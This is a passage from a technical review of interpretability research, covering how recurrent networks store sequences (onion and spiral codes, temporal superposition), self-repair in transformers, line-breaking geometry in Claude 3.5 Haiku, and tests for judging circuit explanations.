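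If recall stayed the same after the edit, the model would be storing the item somewhere else, perhaps by copying it between layers. If recall fell by the same amount at every distance, the edit would have damaged the model without showing that its eigenvalues set the timescale.

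## Are stored items directions in the state?

A network needs more than slow decay to recall a list, because its state has to hold several items at once and keep them in order. Under the strong linear representation hypothesis, the state gives each position in the list its own directions, so a researcher could replace one item without disturbing the others. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to repeat short strings and found that the small ones separated the items by the magnitude of their representations rather than by direction.

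The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but have a single state vector. Each string had one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30. After an end marker, the network had to repeat the string in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new strings perfectly, networks with 64 units repeated 97%, and larger networks repeated nearly all of them. Information about the string can reach the output only through the state at the end of the string, so that state must contain the whole string.

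### Three guesses about nine tokens

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. These directions need not line up with individual units. Csordás and colleagues therefore used a version of *distributed alignment search*, which learns where to intervene:

1. Choose a target string, such as "b d a c". Make a base string with wrong tokens at positions 1 and 3, and a source string with wrong tokens at positions 2 and 4.
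2. Run the network on both strings and multiply each final state by the same rotation matrix, which gives the state new coordinates.
3. Assign each new coordinate to one position or to none. Overwrite the base's coordinates for positions 1 and 3 with those of the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network continue. If the hypothesis is right, it will produce "b d a c".

Training adjusts the rotation and the assignment while the network's own weights stay fixed.

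The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens, here "b d", "d a" and "a c". Since the network sees its own last output, it could look for the pair that begins with that token and produce the other half. (It would need something more for strings in which a token occurs twice.)

The table shows how often each kind of edit produced exactly the target string, averaged over five networks of each size:

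| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position subspaces | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Pair subspaces | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled difference of embeddings | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The search can find subspaces in a network of 64 units, so the zeros probably don't mean that it is too weak for small networks. In networks that received no feedback while repeating the string, editing pair subspaces succeeded 95% of the time at that size.

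The third hypothesis came from watching the gates. A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the proposed new content, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the gate $z_t$ determines how much of the new content enters. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, and each unit kept what it had at that moment. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together. If a gate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 to 0.01, for example, three successive tokens end up with weights of about 0.80, 0.10 and 0.01.

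This suggested that every position uses the same directions and that a token's magnitude marks its place. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation*, because the network recalls the string by peeling off one layer at a time. To replace the token at position $j$, they add a scaled difference of embeddings:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

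The intervention learns one embedding $e$ for each of the 30 tokens, along with the vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. It succeeded 87% of the time at 64 units. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could not decay exponentially, success fell to 21%.

These scores support the onion hypothesis less directly than they seem to. Because $s_j$ is a vector, each unit can decay at its own rate, so the edit can change a token's direction as well as its size from one position to the next. With enough units, different rates can even work like separate subspaces, which is roughly how Csordás and colleagues explain the 94% score at 1,024 units. In the small networks, the evidence for a magnitude code is the combination of the successful edit, the failed subspaces, and the gradual closing of the gates.

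### Peeling a state with two numbers

The idea is easiest to follow with two tokens, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, and scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The string "a b a" becomes

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

To recall it, the network repeatedly produces the token with the larger coordinate and subtracts that token at the current scale:

1. The state is (1.01, 0.1), so the first token is *a*. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1).
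2. The second coordinate is now larger, so the next token is *b*. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0).
3. The last token is *a*.

Changing the middle token to *a* means adding $0.1(a - b)$, or (0.1, −0.1). The state becomes (1.11, 0), which decodes as "a a a".

This works as long as each token outweighs all the later ones together. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the one before, then $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ must stay below 1, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.5. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network with $\gamma = 0.4$ that uses one rule for both storage and recall. At every step, it multiplies the current token's embedding by a scale and adds the result to its state. The scale shrinks while the network reads, then switches to −1 and shrinks toward zero again, so each token the network produces cancels its stored copy. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

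Later tokens are stored at very small scales, about 0.0007 for the ninth token at $\gamma = 0.4$. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding would erase the last tokens if they were stored in a single coordinate. The GRUs still used onion codes easily in this format, perhaps because many units hold redundant copies.

Csordás and colleagues also trained decoders on the final states of the 64-unit networks. A linear decoder that predicted the whole string at once was right 1% of the time, and a small feed-forward network was right 4% of the time. A new GRU recovered 98% of strings when it received its own outputs as input, but only 25% when it didn't. Feedback clearly makes decoding much easier, but their conclusion that decoding an onion without it is impossible is too strong, because a decoder could do the same subtractions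 internally, and the GRU did recover a quarter of the strings without feedback.

### Trouble for wiring diagrams and attractors

No direction isolates the second position in the two-number example. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. For the output not to depend on the first token, *a* and *b* must contribute equally, so $w_1 = w_2$. But then the output doesn't depend on the second token either, because it is $1.11\,w_1$ for every string.

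This is awkward for a circuit explanation, which would normally have a node for "the second token" and test it by patching. A sparse autoencoder would probably find one feature for *a* and one for *b*, and a researcher might read the state as a strong *a* with a weak *b*. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the problem, because leaving out the third token adds only $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ to the squared error. A reconstruction could therefore account for 99.99% of the state's squared length and still omit one of the string's three tokens.

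The onion code is just as hard to explain with attractors. The attractors in a flip-flop network remove small disturbances, but in an onion code, small differences are part of the memory. The states for "a b a" and "a b b" are only 0.014 apart, and a network that pulled them to the same point would lose the last token. A separate attractor for every string of nine tokens would require $30^9$, or about 20 trillion, attractors. The state also moves at every step during recall, without settling.

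A dynamical explanation doesn't have to rely on attractors. The closing gates and repeated subtractions are rules for how a state moves, and the gates' behaviour over time led Csordás and colleagues to the right hypothesis. They then tested it by editing the state, a method typical of circuit research.

### How much of a counterexample is it?

One reply is that only small networks depend on the onion code. In GRUs with 512 or more units, each position has its own subspace, and a linear decoder recovers at least 97% of strings. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reported that trained recurrent networks consistently converge on one circuit that binds stored items to variables. The GRU results make a universal solution less plausible, because GRUs of different sizes stored the same strings differently.

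Csordás and colleagues respond that large language models may be under similar pressure, because they also have to fit many features into a limited space. In the GRUs, 30 tokens at nine positions make 270 combinations, while an onion code needs only 30 directions. But limited space can't fully explain the onion code, because the 64-unit networks without feedback solved the task perfectly, and a linear decoder recovered 89% of strings from their states. A network of this size can therefore store the strings mostly linearly, and feedback seems to favor the onion code.

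Another reply is that an onion is linear after all, because the state is a weighted sum of token embeddings. Storing sequences as sums is an old idea. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates how accurately a reader can retrieve items from such sums, including in networks where older items fade. (In an onion, the oldest item is the strongest.)

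This reply correctly describes how the network writes to its state, but not how the state can be read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the readout method matters, even with one dimension and two features. Suppose the state is $f_1 - f_2$, where both features are positive when present and rarely occur together. A readout that sets negative numbers to zero can recover nearly all of both features, one from the state and the other from its negative. A linear readout can explain at most half of each feature's variance.

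Whether an onion code counts as linear therefore depends on the definition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If a vector and a rescaled copy represent the same thing, then *a* in first place and *a* in third place are indistinguishable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the onion code as a counterexample to the strong form, alongside features that transformers arrange in circles, such as the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models but accepts that many features are close to linear. The paper also attributes onion codes to small language models, but Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs.

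The third reply comes from the original paper itself. A nonlinear map can turn an onion state into separate variables. It decodes the tokens one at a time, lists their embeddings, and adds whatever remains of the state after subtracting them:

$$\mathcal{F}(h) = \Big(e_{i_1},\ \dots,\ e_{i_L},\ \ h - \sum_{j} s_j \odot e_{i_j}\Big)$$

Multiplying each embedding by its scale and adding everything up recovers the original state. A researcher can therefore change one variable and map the result back, which is the same as adding the scaled difference of embeddings to the state. The circuit explanation can now include a node for the second token, but that node is the result of a short computation and no longer a direction. The map is fairly constrained, which matters because a researcher who allows any nonlinear map can find almost any variables in a network. At 64 units, the edit has about 2,200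 adjustable numbers, no more than the subspace search that failed.

### Repeating words instead of random tokens

Real sequences are less random than these strings. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for an onion code in a 128-unit LSTM that repeats English words, phoneme by phoneme. The LSTM had learned the 30,000 most frequent words and could also repeat 97% of unfamiliar pseudowords that sounded like English.

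Each phoneme's contribution was measured as the change in the state when the phoneme arrived. The contributions became smaller towards the end of a word, as an onion code predicts. In untrained networks of the same design they stayed about the same size, so training must have produced the decline. However, an onion code also predicts that the same phoneme contributes in the same direction at every position. The directions were similar at nearby positions but close to perpendicular at distant ones.

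Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a *spiral*, in which a contribution turns as it shrinks. They compared versions of the edit by changing one phoneme in a word and checking the LSTM's complete output. When the target was a pseudoword, the original onion formula succeeded 63.1% of the time and the spiral 72.3%. Edits using subspaces for single positions never succeeded, and edits using subspaces for pairs succeeded 17.3% of the time.

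The spiral adds rotation but also lacks the onion formula's linear term, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. In a separate test that did, adding rotation to a scale that only decays raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. Extra flexibility doesn't explain the spiral's advantage over the onion formula, because the spiral has fewer adjustable parameters. Its advantage was greatest from the fourth phoneme on. At late positions, a decaying scale has nearly levelled off and no longer separates one position from the next.

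The word "rotation" is slightly misleading here, because the formula rotates the vector of scales rather than the phoneme's own vector, and then multiplies the two coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate's scale therefore follows a shrinking wave and can change sign, much like the readout of a mode with a complex eigenvalue. The written vector changes direction with position, but it doesn't rotate rigidly.

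The size of the spiral's advantage also depends on the test. When the target was a real word, the onion formula reached 90.1% accuracy and the spiral 92.7%. When both the original and the target were real words, both methods exceeded 99%. Starting the phoneme vectors from the LSTM's own input embeddings mattered as much as the rotation did, raising the spiral's accuracy from 72% to 81%. An edit with a separately learned scale for each position reached at most 78% with the usual starting vectors, compared with 73% for the spiral in the same test. The spiral is thus a better summary of this LSTM than the onion, but Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network, at one size and in one language. They expect networks of other sizes may use other codes.

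They also analysed recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine patients, implanted to monitor epilepsy, as the patients listened to short sentences. Activity changed less from one phoneme to the next later in a word (rank correlation −0.38 over 1,110 phonemes). Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, which could weaken the response, but the decline also appeared among phonemes that were about equally predictable. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the brain uses this decline to keep phonemes in order, and neurons that adapt to continuing sound might produce a similar decline. The researchers also had too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation.

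In *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, Ritter and Chadwick (2026) report that networks optimised for working memory also develop rotation and match some features of recordings from the prefrontal cortex. The journal assessed the evidence as incomplete, partly because the networks are linear.

### One item at several ages

In an onion code, an item stays put until the network subtracts it. The recurrence can also keep moving it. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, study networks that must output whatever they received $k$ steps ago. In a linear network,

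$$h_t = \sum_{s \ge 0} W^s\, w_0\, x_{t-s}$$

where $w_0$ is the direction in which a new input enters. An input of age $s$ lies along $w_s = W^s w_0$, so one kind of input has a different direction at every age. When the network must distinguish more ages than it has dimensions, the directions overlap. The researchers call this *temporal superposition*.

Suppose a two-unit network has to delay its input by three steps, and each step rotates the state by 90° and multiplies its length by 0.6. The output unit reads along the direction that an input reaches at age 3, and it replaces negative values with zero. Inputs of age 0 and 2 are perpendicular to that direction, and an input of age 1 points the opposite way, so none of them affects the output. An input of age 7 points in that direction again, but with only 13% of the strength it had at age 3.

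The arrangement fails when inputs arrive close together. An input of age 1 contributes −0.6 along the output direction and one of age 3 contributes 0.216, so the sum is negative and the older input never appears. Consistent with this, Sharma, Proca and colleagues found that in trained networks the directions for ages 0 to $k$ spread over about 270°, as in this example, when inputs were rare, but stayed within about 90° when inputs were frequent.

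A linear recurrence can only forget gradually, as old inputs spiral in towards zero. Networks with a nonlinear recurrence can drop an input as soon as they no longer need it. They also drop entire kinds of input when memory capacity is limited. With two units and five kinds of input, the networks kept all five when there was no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only the most important one for longer delays. Storing an input improves performance only if the network keeps it until the end of the delay.

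This work assumes that stored items are directions, so it can't settle whether they are. Its theory is also limited to very small networks, inputs that arrive independently, and a fixed delay. However, it shows that a direction may have no fixed meaning. In the example, a dictionary that labels a direction "input A" would also have to record how long ago A arrived.

### Memories on a torus

Networks can store continuous quantities, such as angles, as well as discrete tokens. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, trained networks to receive two angles in sequence and output them in the same order after a variable delay. Each pair of angles gives a different state, and together the states form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each way around it. Storing more angles requires a higher-dimensional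 torus.

The sensitivity $\|\partial x/\partial\theta_i\|$ measures how far the state $x$ moves when one stored angle $\theta_i$ changes slightly. These sensitivities hardly changed during the delay. When the network began to recall the first angle, it compressed the torus along the second, then did the reverse when it came to recall the second. The network also changed the orientation of the torus, so that the direction carrying the angle being recalled lined up with the output weights.

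If each angle had its own subspace, perpendicular to the other, the torus would be flat in the mathematical sense, with zero curvature everywhere, like a sheet of paper rolled up without stretching. Pellegrino and Chadwick found regions of positive and negative curvature, so this network did not store the two angles in fully separate subspaces.

A list of fixed points would miss much of this, because the network recalls the angles while its state is still moving. However, networks with different connections can produce the same geometry, so the geometry isn't enough to identify the mechanism. The measure also depends on small changes to a stored item, so it doesn't apply directly to the tokens in an onion code, which are discrete.

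### Looking for such codes in large models

Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion codes could arise in transformers and state-space models, but they didn't test this. Such codes may not be common, because they suit recall in a fixed order, where a network has to remove four items to reach the fifth. Language models often need one particular item from the middle of a text, and a transformer can reread it through attention. Onion codes are more likely in fixed-size recurrent states. Normalisation wouldn't rule them out, because dividing a whole vector by its length preserves the ratios between the onion's layers.

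A researcher could ask a model to copy a short list while preventing it from rereading the original tokens, so the list has to pass through a single state. If the model can still copy the list, the researcher could learn embeddings and scales from some tokens and positions and use them to edit others. If the model uses an onion code, swapping the scales of two items should swap their positions in the list. In the two-number example, adding $0.9(b - a)$ to the state for "a b a" gives (0.11, 1), which decodes as "b a a". Noise should corrupt the end of the list first, since an error of 0.02 in the example is enough to corrupt the third token but not the first two.

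A successful onion edit wouldn't by itself show that a model uses an onion code, because such edits also worked on the large GRUs, where positions had their own subspaces. Changing the token fed back to the model would distinguish the hypotheses better. Suppose the stored list is "a b c d" and the model has just produced *a*, but the researcher feeds back *c* instead. A model that keeps positions in separate subspaces and counts its steps should continue with *b*. One that stores pairs should look up what follows *c* and produce *d*. A model with an onion code should produce *a* again, because *a* hasn't been subtracted from the state.

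## Does the computation divide into components?

An onion code gives no token a direction of its own, yet researchers could still edit one token at a time once they had found the right variables. A circuit explanation needs the same to be true of computation. There must be some set of parts, short enough to list, that accounts for the behaviour. Critics often object that neural networks compute in a "distributed" way, but the word covers three different situations:

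- A computation may involve many neurons and still be simple in another basis, as in the network of 1,000 neurons that holds an average. Barack and Krakauer's argument about populations mostly concerns such cases, and a circuit researcher can answer it by choosing different units.
- Several heads or layers may be able to do the same job. The parts exist, but the usual tests can miss them.
- The output may depend on combinations of parts in ways that no short list of parts and connections captures. Only this would defeat circuit explanation itself.

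### Removing one part at a time

Suppose two parts contribute $a$ and $b$ to the output $\min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$. Removing either part leaves the output at 1, and removing both takes it to 0. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the output were $\min(a, b)$ instead, removing either part would take it to 0, so the two separate effects would add up to twice the effect of removing both.

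A common remedy is to average a part's effect over every order of removal. This gives each part a credit of one half in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish spare copies from parts that work only together. The examples differ in the interaction term $s_a s_b$. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are 1 when the corresponding part is present and 0 when it is missing, the spare copies give $s_a + s_b - s_a s_b$, and the parts that work only together give $s_a s_b$.

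Ten parts have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test for every behaviour. Spare copies of a part are easier to find by removing all the parts and restoring one at a time, since either copy alone brings back the whole output. But this procedure misses parts that only work together, so researchers also have to remove parts one at a time from the intact model.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a language model often compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one, an effect known as *self-repair*. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first known case. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then studied it by removing whole layers on a set of factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads on ordinary training text. They measured

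$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where the logit is the score of the correct next token and DE, the direct effect, is what the head itself adds to that score. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the removed head's own contribution. Some of it happens without any other head or neuron compensating. The model divides the residual stream by its length before the output, and removing a head usually shortens the stream. If the stream is 2% shorter, the remaining scores rise by about 2%, so a score of 15 gains about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may explain about 30% of the repair.

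A later part that always opposes a head can give the same self-repair measurement as one that takes over when the head is removed, although the word "repair" suggests only the second. Suppose a head adds 1 and a later part adds −0.4 times whatever the head adds, for a total of 0.6. Removing the head lowers the total by 0.6 and the direct effect by 1, so self-repair is 0.4, even though nothing has taken over and the output is now zero. A backup that adds 0 while the head is present and 0.4 after its removal would get the same score.

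GPT-2 small has both kinds of component. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall and colleagues, 2023) reports that when researchers removed the model's three main name mover heads, two heads that push down already-promoted names accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads worked by a different mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally comes from such standing counterweights. They studied four chat models judging whether statements are true. In each model they found one or two "core" neurons that support the verdict, and moved them gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite verdict (−1). A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, the contribution of a later direction $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

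$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the core, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to the responses at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at two other values with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

This is good evidence that many compensating parts respond in proportion, but it doesn't show they are all counterweights. Some directions contributed almost nothing before the intervention, as a backup would. The researchers also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues credit the core with 53–57% of the verdict, but they reverse its signal instead of removing it, so a core that carried the whole verdict would score 200%. If the contributions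 simply add, the core's actual share is a little over a quarter.

Other experiments also point to a mixture. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup heads contributed more and more, while copy suppression faded almost to zero. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found compensation in a hybrid vision model, and it depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

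Layers also oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas a solver taking small steps would be expected to give 1. If both additions have the same length, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one added. The pattern was absent early in training, and GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models never showed it.

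Self-repair therefore makes removal experiments harder to interpret, because the measured effect combines a part's own contribution with every response to its absence, but it doesn't show that the computation has no parts.

### Counting characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trace line breaking, a computation that many attention heads jointly perform. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prose wrapped to a fixed width, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks well. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits.

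The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve (a one-dimensional *manifold*), and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 even though the curve is not straight. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need a huge range of values or crowd neighbouring counts together, and a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would take 150 dimensions.

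The researchers also found ten sparse features for the count. Each is active over a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters, and usually two are active at once. The relative strengths of the active features show where the count falls between them, so the ten features and the curve describe the same representation. When the researchers replaced the activation for one count with the average for another, changing only the part in the six-dimensional space, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

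The curve makes the comparison with the line width easy. In a simplified version, put each count $i$ on a circle at $u_i = (\cos\frac{2\pi i}{T}, \sin\frac{2\pi i}{T})$, with $T$ larger than any count, and do the same for each width $k$. An attention head can rotate the counts by a fixed angle before comparing them:

$$\langle R_\varepsilon u_i,\, u_k\rangle = \cos\frac{2\pi(k-i-\varepsilon)}{T}$$

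The score is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width. If the counts lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply $i$ by $k$, and that product has no peak.

Haiku has heads that work this way. Several use different offsets, because a single head responds almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

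Several attention heads compute the character count together. In the first layer, each important head attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It uses this pattern to roughly estimate the count, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97.

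The computation is therefore spread over many heads but still divides into parts, because the heads' outputs add up and each head has a job that can be described. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@" in code listings, and the account led to the correct prediction that inserting this string into ordinary prose would divert their attention and disrupt the line break. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

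Explaining the comparison feature by feature takes many separate links, while the geometric explanation takes a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". But before using features, they had tried probing and patching and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities.

A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggests that the curve isn't the whole mechanism. Todd, Haklay and colleagues found a similar helix in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model missed the right place to break a line by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small addition to the weights to pull the activations onto an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks, and the error fell to 7.3. Training on the line breaks brought it to 4.6. But copying just the three improved helix coordinates into the original model only lowered the error to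 12.9. Most of the benefit must have come from changes outside those coordinates, even though deleting the directions that contain the helix made the original model much worse.

### Curves and subspaces as units

If a curve is the right unit, moving along it should work better than moving in a straight line. Suppose the months lie on a circle. The midpoint of the straight line from January to July is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months. The route along the circle passes through April or October instead.

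Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried both routes in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's natural ones. They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The last two columns show how closely the resulting path and a straight line matched the fitted curve (1 is a perfect match):

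| Task | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line | Match, path found from outputs | Match, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve strayed 2.8 times less on average than steering along a straight line. The curve was bound to have some advantage, because the researchers fitted it through the average activations for the intermediate answers, which a straight line skips. The backward search is better evidence because it started from the outputs, although it recovered the curve only roughly in the case of ages.

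Researchers currently have to suspect that such structures exist before they can find them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) automates part of the search with an autoencoder whose units are small subspaces instead of single directions. In Mistral-7B, one unit represented the months in a ring. Removing its subspace cut the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing an unrelated unit's subspace left it at 84.7%. Adding the month unit's vector at double strength to other prompts raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. Results for weekdays were similar.

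These interventions test whether a group represents months as a category, not whether a researcher can use it to change a prediction from June to July. A separate experiment did change calendar predictions by moving activations around the rings. The method also reconstructs activations less accurately than ordinary sparse autoencoders do. Replacing GPT-2's activations with the method's reconstructions lost 1.3% of the model's performance on a standard scale, compared with 0.3–0.4% for the ordinary autoencoders.

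### Are features the model's own units?

The *strong feature hypothesis* adds to the strong linear representation hypothesis the claim that features make up the whole computation and that people can state what each one means. Sceptics doubt this even where features are useful, because dictionary learning produces a list of directions whether or not the model is organised that way.

The training penalty can create extra units. Suppose a model uses two perpendicular directions and the activation is (3, 3). A dictionary with only those directions needs two coefficients of 3, so its penalty is $6\lambda$. If it adds a diagonal direction, one coefficient of 4.24 is enough and the penalty falls to $4.24\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature that fills a subspace evenly, some additional directions always lower this kind of penalty, even though the original ones can already reconstruct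 everything. Their proof doesn't cover autoencoders that limit the number of active features directly.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes some of them. If so, a feature found at one layer may never affect the model's output. Magnitude codes, such as the onion code, also make it harder to divide the computation into components.

Features are still useful. The ten count features led researchers to a mechanism they had failed to find without them. But successful interventions on a feature don't show that the model uses features as its units of computation.

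### Dividing the weights instead

Circuit researchers can also start from the weights instead of the activations. *Parameter decomposition* writes the weights as a sum of pieces, $\theta = \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots$, and looks for simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced a version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. One piece can include weights from several layers, so in principle the method could treat the five counting heads as one mechanism.

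On toy networks with known answers, their method recovered features in superposition and mechanisms spread over more than one layer. But it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with a method that splits each weight matrix into very simple (rank-one) pieces. It predicts which pieces an input needs, then weakens the others by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The new method worked on somewhat larger toy networks, though these are still much simpler than a language model, and its pieces need grouping to describe a mechanism that spans several matrices.

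Weakening many parts together helps with redundancy. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example, the method can't classify both parts as unnecessary, because weakening them to 0.3 and 0.2 would lower the output to 0.5. But it can keep $a$ and treat $b$ as unnecessary, so the explanation would reproduce the output while omitting the backup, $b$.

### What would show that a computation is irreducible?

A failed search for parts can't prove that none exist, because the researcher may have used the wrong units. For example, the parity of ten parts is whether an odd or even number of them are present. If each part is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the polynomial for parity needs all 1,023 possible terms, from single parts up to the product of all ten. If present is coded as −1 and absent as +1, parity is a single term, the product of the ten numbers.

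Researchers can, however, test whether a computation is irreducible relative to a stated set of units, such as directions, subspaces, curves and pieces of the weights. They would look for the shortest explanation in those units that reproduces a behaviour on $n$ kinds of input to a fixed accuracy, including when they change several parts at once, and then increase $n$. The explanation should soon stop growing if the computation divides into reusable parts, and otherwise should keep growing until it is about as long as the weights, which already describe the computation completely.

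Two comparison networks would make the result convincing. One would memorise random answers, which have no short explanation because 10,000 random yes-or-no answers almost always take about 10,000 bits to describe. The other would contain a known circuit, to test whether the method can find it. It would be reasonable to conclude that the real behaviour is irreducible if the method found the known circuit and the model handled new inputs well, but the explanation of the real behaviour still grew longer in the same way as the explanation of the memorised answers.

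Line breaking seems to be the opposite case, since the same heads and rotations work for many different widths. Attribution graphs give little insight on many prompts, but this is weak evidence that the computation is irreducible. A graph that holds attention fixed can't explain even the simple rotation in these heads.

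## Which explanations predict more and leave less out?

A complete list of a network's weights reproduces everything the network does, but nobody learns much from reading it. "It counts positive and negative words" is easy to understand but gets "not bad" wrong. Researchers therefore need several tests, because an explanation can pass one and fail another:

| Test | What a researcher checks | An account that fails |
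|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Does it predict outputs for inputs that played no part in finding it? | The rule that GPT-2 small rejects the repeated name, when both names are repeated |
| Interventions | Does it predict the effect of changing the network's internals? | The addition graph that implied 92 when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 91 |
| Outside the training range | Does it predict where the network breaks down? | The two-state parity automaton, for a transformer that counts 1s |
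| Faithfulness | Does it reproduce the behaviour when run in place of the network? | The linearised sentiment network |
| Completeness | Does it include everything that produces the behaviour? | A circuit that omits a backup head |
| Brevity | Is it much shorter than the network? | The list of weights |
| Uniqueness | Do the tests rule out its rivals? | One of two identical heads, named as the one responsible |

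*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in language models and tested how edits to the prompt changed it. AI agents with tools for reading the models' activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The study didn't test explanations based on circuits or attractors, but it suggests that such explanations should at least predict more than someone could guess from a network's behaviour.

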